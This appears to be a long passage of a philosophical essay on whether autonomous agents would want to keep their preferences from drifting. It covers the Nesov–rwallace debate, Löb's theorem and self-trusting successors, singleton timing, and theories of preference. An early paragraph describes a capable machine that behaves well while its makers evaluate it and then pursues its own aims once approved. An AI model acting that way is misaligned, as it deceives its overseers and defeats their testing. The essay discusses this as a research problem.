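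rwallace replied that before a compiler (a program that translates other programs) can handle a complex program, its developers have to test and debug it on a series of simpler ones, each more challenging than the last. He said that building a mind is astronomically harder, so the need for gradual development is greater too. Nesov thought that a representative set of trivial test cases could be enough. Some languages are simple enough for someone to write a perfectly correct translator between them, yet expressive enough for enormous programs. If each operation means the same thing wherever it occurs, the translator can handle the operations one at a time, and the size of the program doesn't matter. He blamed most failures of real translators on languages that nobody has specified correctly and clearly. rwallace replied that by that standard nothing in the world is well specified, "not even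 pure mathematics".

Suppose a language has 50 operations, and the testers have checked that the translator handles each of them correctly on its own. If the operations never interfere with one another, those checks are enough. But 50 operations form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair has a one in a thousand chance of interacting in a way the testers didn't foresee, the chance that none do is 0.999¹²²⁵, or about 29 per cent. Nesov was describing a language whose specification rules out such interactions, whereas rwallace had in mind the software he knew.

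Both were probably right about the case they had in mind, but human preference doesn't fit Nesov's case very well. A translator needs to know what counts as the program and what it means for two programs to do the same thing. Translating a preference would require a precise account of what a person would judge best on reflection, which Nesov admitted he didn't have. An exact copy of a person's mind would preserve the preference without that account, but it would be as prone to drift as the original.

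Staged testing also has a weakness. Nesov pointed out that a sufficiently clever machine with the wrong preference will behave well while it expects its makers to judge it by its behaviour, then return to its own aims once they have approved it. People also can't recognise the right preference, because they don't know what their own is. The tests rwallace wanted could show that a machine was competent, and they might catch many errors in a machine too simple to deceive anyone. Its makers would learn much less from them about what a very capable machine wanted.

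### The Löbian obstacle

A builder who overcame these problems would face another. To last, a singleton will have to improve itself or build successors, and it should do so only if it has good reason to trust the result. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, showed that such trust is surprisingly hard to justify for an agent that relies on proof.

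Suppose a machine looks after the orchard and acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the act is safe. T is a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic, so it can be used to reason about proofs, including proofs in T. The machine is considering a faster successor that would use the same rule and the same T. From the successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor will act only if T proves the act safe. To approve the successor, the machine must also establish that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

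Here □φ means "T proves φ". The machine needs T to prove □φ → φ, where φ is the statement that a given act is safe. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. His argument uses a self-referential sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ, so L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

1. If T proves L, then T proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
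2. If T proves L, then T can also check that proof, so T proves □L.
3. From these two results, T would get a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L, and by step 4 it proves φ.

The machine can therefore prove "if T proves this act safe, then it is safe" only if it can already prove the act safe. If it could prove that statement for every act in advance, T would prove that every act was safe, including bulldozing the orchard. The machine could instead check the successor's acts one by one, but then it would have to foresee everything the successor was going to do, and it wants a faster successor because it can't. People looking at T from outside may have excellent reasons to trust it, but the machine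 can't derive those reasons within T.

One way round this is to start with a stronger system, T+1, which is T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. A machine that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation then has a weaker system than the one before, so a machine that starts ten levels up can approve only ten generations of successors. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps.

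Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways to keep trust from running out, though neither suits a real agent. One leads the agent to conclude that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The other adds an unspecified number k that falls by one at each handover. A large enough k covers any finite number of handovers, but it's unclear what k would mean to a real agent.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver took another approach. He added to arithmetic a notion of what one may assert, which produced systems that can, in a sense, verify their own soundness. Weaver found it much easier to justify trust in a second agent that only thinks than in one that also acts, because an agent that lets its successor act has to endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. A machine that only thinks could advise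 the owner of the field but couldn't stop a bulldozer, so it would not be a singleton.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences like L, and it proposes two new logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Another approach is to reason with probabilities instead of proofs, since Löb's theorem doesn't hold there. In 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Any plan that involves self-modification can be replaced by one that produces the same outward behaviour without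 it, so if the agent's utility depends only on outward behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later self.

Their more realistic agent makes one choice at a time without knowing what it will choose later, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is a probability q that it presses red on the other occasion, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds. It would then gain by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent won't prefer any self-modification if there are no such traps and several other assumptions hold, including that each modification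 changes only one later response. They admit that one of these assumptions is very strong, namely that the agent knows how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes this assumption by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the result, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. The agent is guaranteed to keep its design only if the error also shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all the available modifications together.

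Small errors matter because a permanent singleton would change itself many times. If each change has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving its preference, the chance that the preference survives a thousand changes is about 37 per cent. If each change has a 99.99 per cent chance, it is about 90 per cent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only that an AI trust its successor approximately and for a limited period, which might be enough for a caretaker but not for Nesov's singleton.

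Other papers concern checking in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide, for every self-modifying program, whether a given safety property will survive the next modification. Adding a supervisor doesn't help if the supervisor can modify itself, because then something has to check the supervisor, and so on without end. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives related limits for agents that accept a modification only after verifying it.

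These results rule out a method that works for every program, but a builder needs only one design that it can verify. Similarly, no procedure can tell whether any two given programs do the same thing, but a correct translator, as in Nesov's example, can still preserve what every program does. A builder could also avoid part of the problem by giving up some self-improvement. One commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, preferred to study AI with a "fixed meta level" in its learning algorithm, which might still become very powerful and would be easier to prove things about.

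Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate without a singleton. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a program that reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof of limited length that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two copies meet, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists, and both copies find it and cooperate if the program can search far enough. This supports Hanson's view that agents can keep the peace without a ruler, at least if they can read each other's code. It also supports Yudkowsky's fear that humans, whose minds can't be inspected in this way, would be left out.

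### Building now or later

An agent that would welcome a working singleton may still be wrong to build one. If a singleton built today has a 50 per cent chance of having the right preference, and the right preference has a 60 per cent chance of governing the future if the agent never builds one, then the agent should not build one today.

Now suppose that a year of research would raise the chance of success to 70 per cent, but that there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the opportunity during that year, because the agent's own preference drifts or a rival takes over. Building after a year gives 0.95 × 0.70, or 66.5 per cent, which is better than building today and better than never building. If the annual risk stays the same while research yields less and less, the agent should wait a little longer but not indefinitely:

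| Years of research | Chance the opportunity remains | Chance of success if it builds then | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 78% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 80% | 68.6% |

In these figures, every failure counts as equally bad, but a future shaped by many agents with somewhat different values may be much better than one under a singleton with the wrong preference. Suppose a future ruled by the right preference is worth 1 and a failed attempt to build, including a lost opportunity, is worth 0. If the agent never builds, it has a 60 per cent chance of 1 and a 40 per cent chance of some other future worth v, so the expected value is 0.6 + 0.4v. This exceeds 0.704, the value of the best plan in the table, when v is above 0.26. Someone who shares Hanson's relaxed view of changing values should therefore not build the singleton, while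 someone who shares Yudkowsky's fears should build it after two years.

Hurrying can look sensible if another agent is also building. A year's delay might then carry a 30 per cent risk, so building after a year would give a 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, chance of a good future. The chance without building might fall from 60 to 40 per cent. If failures are again worth nothing, the agent does best to build at once, even though this carries a 50 per cent chance of permanently installing the wrong preference. If its rival makes the same calculation, both will rush. Bostrom lists arms races among the problems that a singleton could solve, but the two builders would have to solve this one before a singleton existed, perhaps by letting each other read their code.

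## The objection that some agents do not want it

In the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, rwallace objected that he didn't want reflective consistency, and he gave three reasons. He cared how an outcome came about, and wouldn't accept a good one reached by unethical means. He doubted that he had a single ranking of all outcomes. He also thought he might be wrong about some of his preferences, and should be more tentative where he was more likely to be wrong.

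These reasons bear directly on the four-step argument, which starts from an agent that judges possible futures by its present preference. A refusal without them would prove little, since people often have reasons they haven't noticed. If rwallace leaves some futures unranked, he may lose nothing he can identify by drifting from one to another. If he cares about means, the future with the best results may not be the one he should bring about. And if he is mistaken about what he prefers, he may preserve the mistake. He could still accept that Gandhi should refuse the murder pill, but he lacks a reason to preserve the whole of his preference.

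### All agents or most

Nesov's original claim had no exceptions, and rwallace called his own case a "disproof by counterexample". Nesov then edited his comment to add the passage about the two thresholds, where he claims only that "most autonomous agents" would seek to construct a consistent agent with the same preference.

A single agent that doesn't want consistency refutes the claim that all autonomous agents want it, provided that the agent is autonomous in Nesov's sense, which a human may not be. But it is only weak evidence against the weaker claim that most do. If 90 per cent of agents want consistency and twenty agents read the thread, the chance that at least one reader doesn't want it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Since readers who disagree are the most likely to comment, we should expect a refusal like rwallace's even if Nesov's weaker claim is true.

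However, rwallace introduced his reasons with "like other people". If most people share those reasons, and would still hold them after reflection, the weaker claim fails for humans too, but he gave no evidence of how many do. Nesov didn't say which population he meant by "most". It could be the people now alive or every AI anyone might build, and nobody has surveyed either.

### The charge of obsession

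Before Nesov supplied his definition, rwallace had in mind an agent that would put all its resources into a single goal, commit any crime to achieve it, and refuse to ever consider changing it. He said the closest English description was "deranged monomaniacal sociopath" and that no group of humans had ever been like that. Nesov replied that rwallace had read an unintended meaning into the term.

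The part about a single goal is mistaken. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines writing human values as a sum,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …,

with hundreds of terms for the hundreds of drives in human psychology. He adds that people don't really run on utility functions. An AI that received only the first ten terms might protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty, because liberty wasn't on its list. Yudkowsky therefore shares the fear of an obsessive machine, but he traces it to what the designers left out. An agent can preserve 245 concerns as well as one. The owner of the field could want an orchard, friendly neighbours and free Sundays, and keep wanting all three.

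The part about refusing to change is closer to the truth. Nesov took the dispute to be about whether people have a precise preference that they are unwilling to modify, though they probably can't stop it from changing. But an agent may have reasons to change its preference in a bargain or under a threat, and it can always revise its beliefs and plans.

The part about crime is harder to answer. Suppose the owner values each year of orchard at 1 and burning down the parking company's office at −20. She will burn it down if that secures more than 20 extra years of orchard. If the penalty is 1,000, she needs more than 1,000 extra years, but a singleton that plans for a million years will have them. An agent that adds up its concerns in this way will commit a crime whenever enough is at stake. Someone who thinks arson is wrong however much is at stake needs a rule against it, because no finite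 penalty would always prevent it.

### What an agent would want on reflection

Nesov's main defence is that rwallace reported only what he wants now, not what he would want on ideal reflection. The best-known proposal based on such idealised wants is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a plan for deciding what a superintelligent AI should do.

Yudkowsky introduces his idea of volition with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for box A. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Other cases require more guesswork. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once somebody explained it, medium-distance if he would need long education and argument first, and long-distance if his present self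 would find the result incomprehensible.

The full proposal applies this to humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would look for wishes on which many people's volitions strongly agree, and give less weight to a volition where it is unpredictable or contradicts itself. Yudkowsky at first wanted the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. Later in the same essay he decided this rule might not belong in the starting design, since the AI's first task was to find out what design people wanted. rwallace thought the whole idea was "lunacy" and was glad to think it impossible.

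Rwallace's refusal would be like Fred's request for box A if he refused only because he took consistency to mean obsession with one goal. An explanation would then change his answer. But after Nesov supplied his definition, rwallace gave reasons that didn't depend on the misunderstanding. Yudkowsky thinks that, between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should override him and claim to be acting for him, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. This restricts what others may do in rwallace's name, but it doesn't establish what he would conclude after much more thought.

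Yudkowsky's remark that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection" gives Nesov less support than it seems to. Yudkowsky means that people have traits they would change if they could. In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Fred wants to get rid of part of his present character, but it doesn't follow that he wants to keep his preference from ever changing.

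The proposal also does not assume that people would welcome it. If their extrapolated volitions rejected the procedure itself, the AI would replace itself with something they did want, or shut down. Yudkowsky considers an AI that learns to predict people, and then predicts that they wouldn't want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul.

The appeal to reflection doesn't support either side by itself, because it means that neither rwallace's present refusal nor the present agreement of anyone who sides with Nesov settles the question. To show that an agent would want consistency on reflection, Nesov still needs the argument about what an agent loses through drift.

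### Is the claim true by definition?

Nesov admitted to a critic that his definition of preference was a tautology. That is harmless in itself, as it is with "a bachelor is an unmarried man," but it would be a problem if the definition also made his claim about agents automatically true.

An agent might not prefer consistency even if its preference is defined as whatever it would judge best on reflection, since it might judge something else best. The owner of the field might conclude, after unlimited thought, that she should decide again at sixty. Nesov allowed for this. He agreed that stopping moral growth would be undesirable, and said that in that case human preference did not include stopping it.

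The claim's defenders can make it true by definition by counting reflection as ideal only once the agent wants to preserve its preference. Anyone who refuses then has more reflecting to do. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant said that people who keep removing inconsistencies from their beliefs about their preferences necessarily end up with a single consistent set. The other replied that his own reflection had shown him the opposite, and asked how anyone could check that he hadn't reflected enough.

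Nesov had placed preference "at the top of meta", meaning that it governs every other consideration, including how values may develop. The critic of Nesov's definition also replied that there was probably no top, "and if there is, there's nothing human about it". People can describe their values more or less abstractly. How abstract they should be depends on the costs, the benefits and how certain they are, and they can't weigh those things without using the values they are trying to examine.

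Suppose the owner of the field tries two ways of reflecting, both with full information. When she stays calm, she concludes that a meadow is best and that calm people judge most wisely. When she keeps a vivid memory of her grandfather's apple trees, she concludes that an orchard is best and that calm people miss what matters. Each way of reflecting leads her to endorse that same way. If she would also want consistency after reflecting calmly, but not after reflecting the other way, there may be no single fact about whether she would want it.

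The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with letting an idealised self determine what one should value. Yudkowsky accepts a version of indeterminacy. He writes that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and that he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Nesov can't take the same position in his answer to rwallace, because the choice of starting point might decide whether rwallace turns out to want consistency.

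Nesov replied to the critic that his own definition contains "an implicit problem statement", and that making it mathematically precise was the goal of the theory, so nobody should expect precision at the outset. He added that a critic could defeat the definition by offering a more useful one or by proving that nothing fits it. This is a good defence of the concept as a subject for research, but nobody can use it to correct rwallace without first finding out what he would want on reflection.

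Philosophers have had a similar argument about reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements and her general principles to each other until they agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, discuss the objection that this is uninformative, because she has no alternative to considering all her reasons and resolving conflicts as she judges best. They reply that defenders should make the account more specific, for example by explaining which adjustments to make when a judgement conflicts with a theory. They also point out that even sketchy versions rule out treating any starting judgement as beyond revision. Nesov's definition also needs to be made more specific. Yudkowsky's is a little more specific, since it includes more knowledge and faster thought, but he too leaves the central step as "something complicated".

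### Why listen to an idealised self?

Suppose somebody completed the theory, and rwallace's idealised self turned out to favour consistency. rwallace could still ask what that had to do with him, because running a procedure on his preferences doesn't by itself change them.

The philosopher David Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, illustrates the difficulty with a watch. We keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if something is good for rwallace only because he wants it, why should we improve his wants before consulting them? We would have an obvious reason if informed wants were better at detecting what is good, but then what is good wouldn't depend on his wanting it. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that,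 at least without strong empirical assumptions, this kind of view can't provide the authoritative standard some people hope for.

Fred's diamond gives Nesov a partial answer. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A only because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there, so giving him box B satisfies a want he already has. If rwallace refuses consistency only because he wrongly expects it to lead to crimes, correcting him serves him in the same way. But if he simply doesn't want to be that sort of agent, becoming consistent would not satisfy any want he already has.

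He did help Nesov's case by admitting that he might be mistaken in some of his preferences, since this means accepting that his present wants are not the final standard. But he could take the standard to be moral truth, or what he would conclude after talking to wise friends, instead of accepting Nesov's.

### What an informed refusal would look like

Nobody can give rwallace unlimited computing power and ask him again. A weaker test of Nesov's claim would be to explain the definition to him, show him how his preference is likely to drift, offer him a free and reliable way to stop the drift, and check whether his reasons rest on a factual mistake. If he kept refusing through many rounds of new information and argument, we could reasonably expect him to go on refusing. A defender of the claim could always reply that the next round might change rwallace's mind, so to keep the claim testable,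 the defender would have to say beforehand how many rounds are enough.

For a simple artificial agent, we can calculate the answer. Suppose the agent values a future with an orchard at 1 and one without at 0, and subtracts 0.4 if it has the power to fix its own preference. Without that power, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting the orchard, so its expected utility is 0.6. With it, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but the expected utility is only 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The agent knows all the relevant facts, does the sum correctly, and declines the power. It would accept if it subtracted only 0.2.

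If this agent also has Nesov's kind of autonomy and dislikes a consistent singleton just as much, it is a counterexample to the claim about all agents, even when "want" means "want on ideal reflection". The counterexample is easy to produce because we specified that the agent would refuse. It does not refute the claim about most agents unless such dislikes are common. They seem more likely in people than in machines, whose designers would have little reason to build them in.

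### Rules about means

rwallace's concern for means may seem to rule out consistency altogether. If a consistent agent has a fixed ranking of results, surely it must do whatever produces the best one? But an agent can also have preferences about its own acts. A preference in Nesov's sense covers what should be done in every state of knowledge, so it can include "do not kill" throughout. An agent that can carry this preference unchanged into the future is reflectively consistent.

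This rule is different from the goal of minimising killings. Suppose a gunman will shoot five people unless the agent shoots an innocent bystander:

| The agent's choice | Killings in total | Killings by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the bystander | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 5 | 0 |

An agent that wants as few killings as possible will shoot, but one that follows the rule "I must not kill" will refuse, even if it agrees that five deaths are worse than one. Yudkowsky follows a rule like this himself. He says he wouldn't murder Steve even if that counted as helping Fred, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

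The rule also differs from the goal of minimising one's own killings. Suppose a drug in the agent's blood will make it kill five people tomorrow, and it can get the antidote only by killing a guard today. An agent with that goal will kill the guard, but the rule forbids it. An agent that follows the rule may therefore want to stop its preference from drifting and still let it drift, if the rule forbids the only way to stop it.

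If the rule is absolute, no ordinary utility function can represent it. Suppose the owner of the field can choose between the meadow for certain and a gamble that gives her the orchard with probability p and otherwise makes her kill somebody. If no orchard could justify any risk of killing, she refuses the gamble for every p below 1 and accepts it when p is exactly 1, because then there is no risk. No value of p makes her indifferent, which violates one of the axioms behind utility functions. She could still preserve the rule, since it determines what she should do in each state of knowledge. But the rule would also forbid her to drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so she probably means something narrower, perhaps a ban on deliberate killing. People often discover such limits only when questioned. Someone who says that killing is never right may allow it in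 self-defence a minute later, so it would be a mistake to make the first answer permanent.

The rule must also forbid its own removal. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because of the killings that would follow. An agent whose only concern about killing is the rule "I must not kill" lacks this reason to refuse. Swallowing the pill kills nobody, so it doesn't break the rule, and the agent no longer has the rule when the killing starts.

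The same gap appears when an agent builds a successor. Suppose the machine that looks after the orchard must not kill trespassers. It can build a successor that follows the same rule and has an 80 per cent chance of saving the orchard, or one without the rule that has a 90 per cent chance. If the rule covers only the machine's own acts, the machine builds the successor without the rule, which may kill a trespasser. If the rule also forbids the machine to create or become an agent that lacks the rule, the machine builds the successor with the 80 per cent chance, and that successor inherits both prohibitions.

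This matters for rwallace's own proposal that the designers of any self-willed AI develop it in stages, constraining what it does and how, until the constraints are an integral part of the system. If such an AI can rewrite itself or build successors, the constraints will last only if it can pass them on and has a reason to do so. So anyone who cares about means, as rwallace does, has a reason to want at least that much consistency in a machine, even if they don't want it for themselves.

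## What autonomy adds to having a preference

Nesov could have answered rwallace's counterexample more directly by pointing out that the claim he had made was about autonomous agents, and that by his own definition a single human with a normal lifespan isn't one. If rwallace has no prospect of open-ended development and little chance of influencing the whole world, his refusal can't refute a claim about agents that have both. Instead, Nesov asked rwallace what he did want, as if the claim covered him too.

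Nesov treats autonomy and preference as separate properties. In the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, rwallace complained that on Nesov's "idiosyncratic" definition no human is autonomous, and neither is any program that anyone has written or has reason to write. Nesov answered that large enough groups of humans are autonomous. He thought human-level AIs would be too, for practical purposes, because even one that didn't qualify could make many copies of itself. Mice aren't autonomous on any of these grounds, but he said they have preferences. Autonomy therefore adds time and power to an agent that may already have a preference.

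### Time and power

The four-step argument for stopping drift doesn't mention autonomy, but an agent's lifespan affects how much it stands to lose. In the earlier model, a 2 per cent yearly chance of drift costs a short-lived agent almost nothing and a very long-lived one nearly everything:

| Years ahead | Total without drift | Expected total with drift | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a mouse) | 2 | 1.94 | 3% |
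| 50 (a person) | 50 | 31.2 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 49.0 | 95% |

An agent needs some power to act on its reason. A mouse can't redesign its brain or build a singleton, and one person can do little more.

This gives Nesov a fair reply to rwallace's refusal as it stands. Someone who expects to live for eighty years may sensibly accept a loss that he would reject if he expected to live for a thousand. But the reply doesn't eliminate the counterexample, because a preference in Nesov's sense covers what should be done in every state of knowledge, including one in which rwallace learns that he will live for ten thousand years and could influence the whole world. His preference already determines whether he would want consistency if he became autonomous. If he still wouldn't, a longer life would make him a counterexample without changing his preference.

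Humanity raises the opposite problem. Nesov is sure that it is autonomous, but it is less clear that it has a preference. Suppose three people own the field together:

- Ann ranks the orchard first, the meadow second and the car park last.
- Ben ranks the meadow first, the car park second and the orchard last.
- Cora ranks the car park first, the orchard second and the meadow last.

Ann and Cora prefer the orchard to the meadow, Ann and Ben prefer the meadow to the car park, and Ben and Cora prefer the car park to the orchard. Each owner's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A different voting rule could produce a ranking for the group, but the owners might disagree about which rule to use. Yudkowsky proposes one such rule, which gives more weight to wishes that people share. Until humanity settles on a rule, Nesov's claim applies most clearly to an agent whose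 preference is in doubt.

### Mice and thermostats

An agent may not need much time or power to have a preference, but commenters disagreed about where its goals come from. rwallace thought that goals must ultimately come from outside the agent, from evolution for animals and from people for machines. Nesov replied that once a system exists, its goals lie in what it does, including everything that happens inside it, though it may not pursue them optimally. Another commenter thought evolution gives animals a kind of control box that influences which goals they form, rather than the goals themselves. The commenter argued that if evolution had simply given people the goals of reproducing and eating nice food, nobody would diet or abstain from sex.

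In another LessWrong discussion, Nesov defined preference as an order on lotteries (gambles) over possible worlds. A possible world here is a complete way things could go, usually with the agent in it. A mouse might rank a world where it finds cheese above one where it meets a cat, and a 90 per cent chance of the cheese above a 50 per cent chance. An agent with such an order looks for actions that will bring about the highest-ranked world it can reach, given what it knows.

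Nesov gave this definition to a critic who had asked how a burglar alarm, a thermostat and a human could all have preferences. The critic accepted it as a useful technical notion but said that it had nothing to do with preferences as people feel them. The critic argued that a thermostat can at most "want" its sensor to match its setting, and that if anyone wants the room to be warm, it is the person who made the thermostat. By the same reasoning, human preferences would belong to natural selection. Since natural selection doesn't want anything, the critic concluded that there are no preferences anywhere, only behaviour.

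That argument rests on a confusion between where a preference comes from and who has it. A woman may have got her love of apple trees from her grandfather, but she is the one who loves them now. The critic's point about thermostats is harder to dismiss, because Nesov's definition fits almost anything. If we rank every world in which a stone lies still above every world in which it moves, the stone's behavior matches that ranking exactly. A ranking must therefore do more than match an agent's behavior to count as the agent's own.

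One thing autonomy might add to a preference is flexibility. If we block a mouse's usual path to the cheese, it will look for another. Knowing that it wants the cheese often lets us predict that it will get there, even if we don't know how. The rule "switch the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, so we learn nothing more by saying that it wants a warm room. But whether mentioning wants helps with prediction depends partly on the observer. A powerful enough mind might predict every movement of a mouse or a human from the state of the brain, and so have no need to mention wants.

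Another possible difference is that an autonomous agent cares about the world itself, not only about the evidence that reaches it. One participant in the discussion imagined having to choose whether his sister would live happily on Mars, cut off from him forever, or die and be impersonated by a chatbot without feelings in cheerful weekly chats. He would forget having chosen. He said he would send her to Mars without hesitation, although the chatbot would give him more pleasant weeks. A thermostat, by contrast, responds only to the temperature at its sensor, so if somebody puts a candle under the sensor, it switches off the heating even in a freezing room.

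The critic replied that the brother was avoiding the immediate pain of imagining his sister's death, so he was still responding to his own experience. The critic may be right about what moves him. But the brother finds the thought painful because his sister dies in it, so his feelings at least track something beyond themselves.

Nesov suspected that an agent's outward behaviour isn't enough to determine its preference, because two programs can respond identically to every input while working differently inside. The economists Schwarz describes, by contrast, think an agent has a preference if it has the right pattern of dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no unified account of preference yet meets the needs of every discipline that uses the concept.

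Mice do fairly well on flexibility, so Nesov is probably right that they have preferences in some sense, but it is less clear that they have them in his idealised sense. We could start helping a mouse reflect by telling it where the cheese is, much as Yudkowsky's Fred needed to know which box held the diamond. But the mouse can't consider whether it ought to like cheese. For that, we would have to turn it into a very different animal, and how we did so would largely determine what it concluded. So there may be no fact about whether the mouse would prefer to go on liking cheese, even if there is one about whether it prefers cheese to oats.

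### When two agents share a preference

An agent that hands over to a successor needs a way to judge whether the successor has the same preference. Comparing how the two rank possible worlds is difficult because they may describe the world in different terms. A religious believer who stops believing in souls, for example, can't use his old ranking as it stands. Researchers on Friendly AI call this the ontology problem. Nesov's test avoids it by comparing only what the two agents think should be done in each state of knowledge.

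Another commenter saw a difficulty with Nesov's claim that everything an agent is, as a mind, belongs to its state of knowledge. If that were true, a person in exactly the state of a machine that values only paperclips would be that machine and would want paperclips, while the machine in the person's state would want whatever he wants. The two would agree about what to want in every state, so they would have the same preference, and so would everybody else.

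Nesov answered that a person and a paperclip machine disagree about what *the machine* should do in the machine's state. Suppose that the owner of the field and the machine have each found a roll of wire. We can ask what an agent in a given state would do, or what each of the two judges that it should do:

| | In the owner's state | In the machine's state |
|---|---|---|
| What any agent in that state would do | Fence the orchard | Make paperclips |
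| What the owner judges should be done | Fence the orchard | Fence the orchard |
| What the machine judges should be done | Make paperclips | Make paperclips |

The commenter's difficulty comes from using the first row, where asking the owner or the machine gives the same answer. Nesov's test compares the second and third rows, where the two disagree about both states.

The commenter then worried that people with a crude picture of the world would be judging what people with a more accurate one should do. Nesov replied that agents, considered as programs, all work only with their own computations, so they don't differ in this way. He expected that no general procedure could decide whether two agents pass his test, though a proof might be possible in special cases, such as exact copies.

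Selfish copies raise a separate problem. Suppose the owner of the field wants to eat the apples herself, and somebody makes an exact copy of her, who also wants them for herself. Nesov said that an exact copy has the same preference as the original. He also suggested a formula that compares what each agent thinks it should do itself. By that formula the two women agree, because each thinks that she should eat the apples. But if we ask both what the copy should do, as in the table, the copy says "eat them" and the original says "leave them for me".

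Which version we use matters for reflective consistency. According to the formula, a selfish agent that copies itself has preserved its preference, but it has also created a rival. If it wants to secure what it values, it needs the stricter version, which requires its successor to serve the original's interests and not merely resemble it.

### A being that doesn't care what it wants

Besides having a short life and little influence, a mouse has no attitude to its own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such a being a wanton. Wantons have desires, which may conflict, but they don't care which desire moves them to act. Frankfurt counted all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children and perhaps some adults.

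Frankfurt used two drug addicts to illustrate what he called a second-order volition, a want about which of one's desires to act on. One addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the second desire. When he gives in, he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt thought only the first is fully a person, because only he has a second-order volition.

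A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, so it might even be autonomous in Nesov's sense, with a long future and great power. Such a wanton could accept the four-step argument and protect its desire for an orchard, just as it would protect the trees. It would then have a want about its own wants and no longer strictly be a wanton, but it may value its desire only as a means of getting orchards.

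A problem arises when the wanton's desires conflict. Suppose the owner of the field is a wanton who wants an orchard on seven days out of ten and a car park on the other three, when it's hot and she can't find anywhere to leave her car. If somebody picks a day at random and offers to let her make her preference permanent, there is a 30 per cent chance that she will choose the car park. An owner who regarded the hot days as lapses would have a reason to wait for cooler weather, but the wanton doesn't. It's unclear how she could choose between her desires even under ideal reflection, since she doesn't side with either.

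People can also oppose one of their desires without having a competing one. Stanford Humanities Center's *preferences among preferences* gives an example from China Miéville's novel *The City & the City*, in which an exhausted detective buys American coffee. His colleague thought he liked it made another way. He replies that he does, but "even more than I like it aj Tyrko, I don't care." He ranks having no preference above the one he has. If he means it, making his taste in coffee permanent would frustrate something he wants.

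Nesov later moved closer to Frankfurt's picture of a person. He said he had long worked with the intuition that a single thing, preference, sums up all that people care about, and that one could extract it for an AI to pursue. He came to think that an agent as a whole can judge any explicit part of itself, including its preference. On that view, an agent could preserve its preference perfectly and still have a reason to revise it.

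### Acting for a mouse or a child

It makes little sense to say that a mouse should want to be reflectively consistent. The mouse can't understand the idea or act on it, and we don't normally criticise a creature for failing to want what it can't conceive of. The same goes for a wanton that is no cleverer than a mouse. We could at least tell a clever wanton that it is overlooking a useful means to what it wants.

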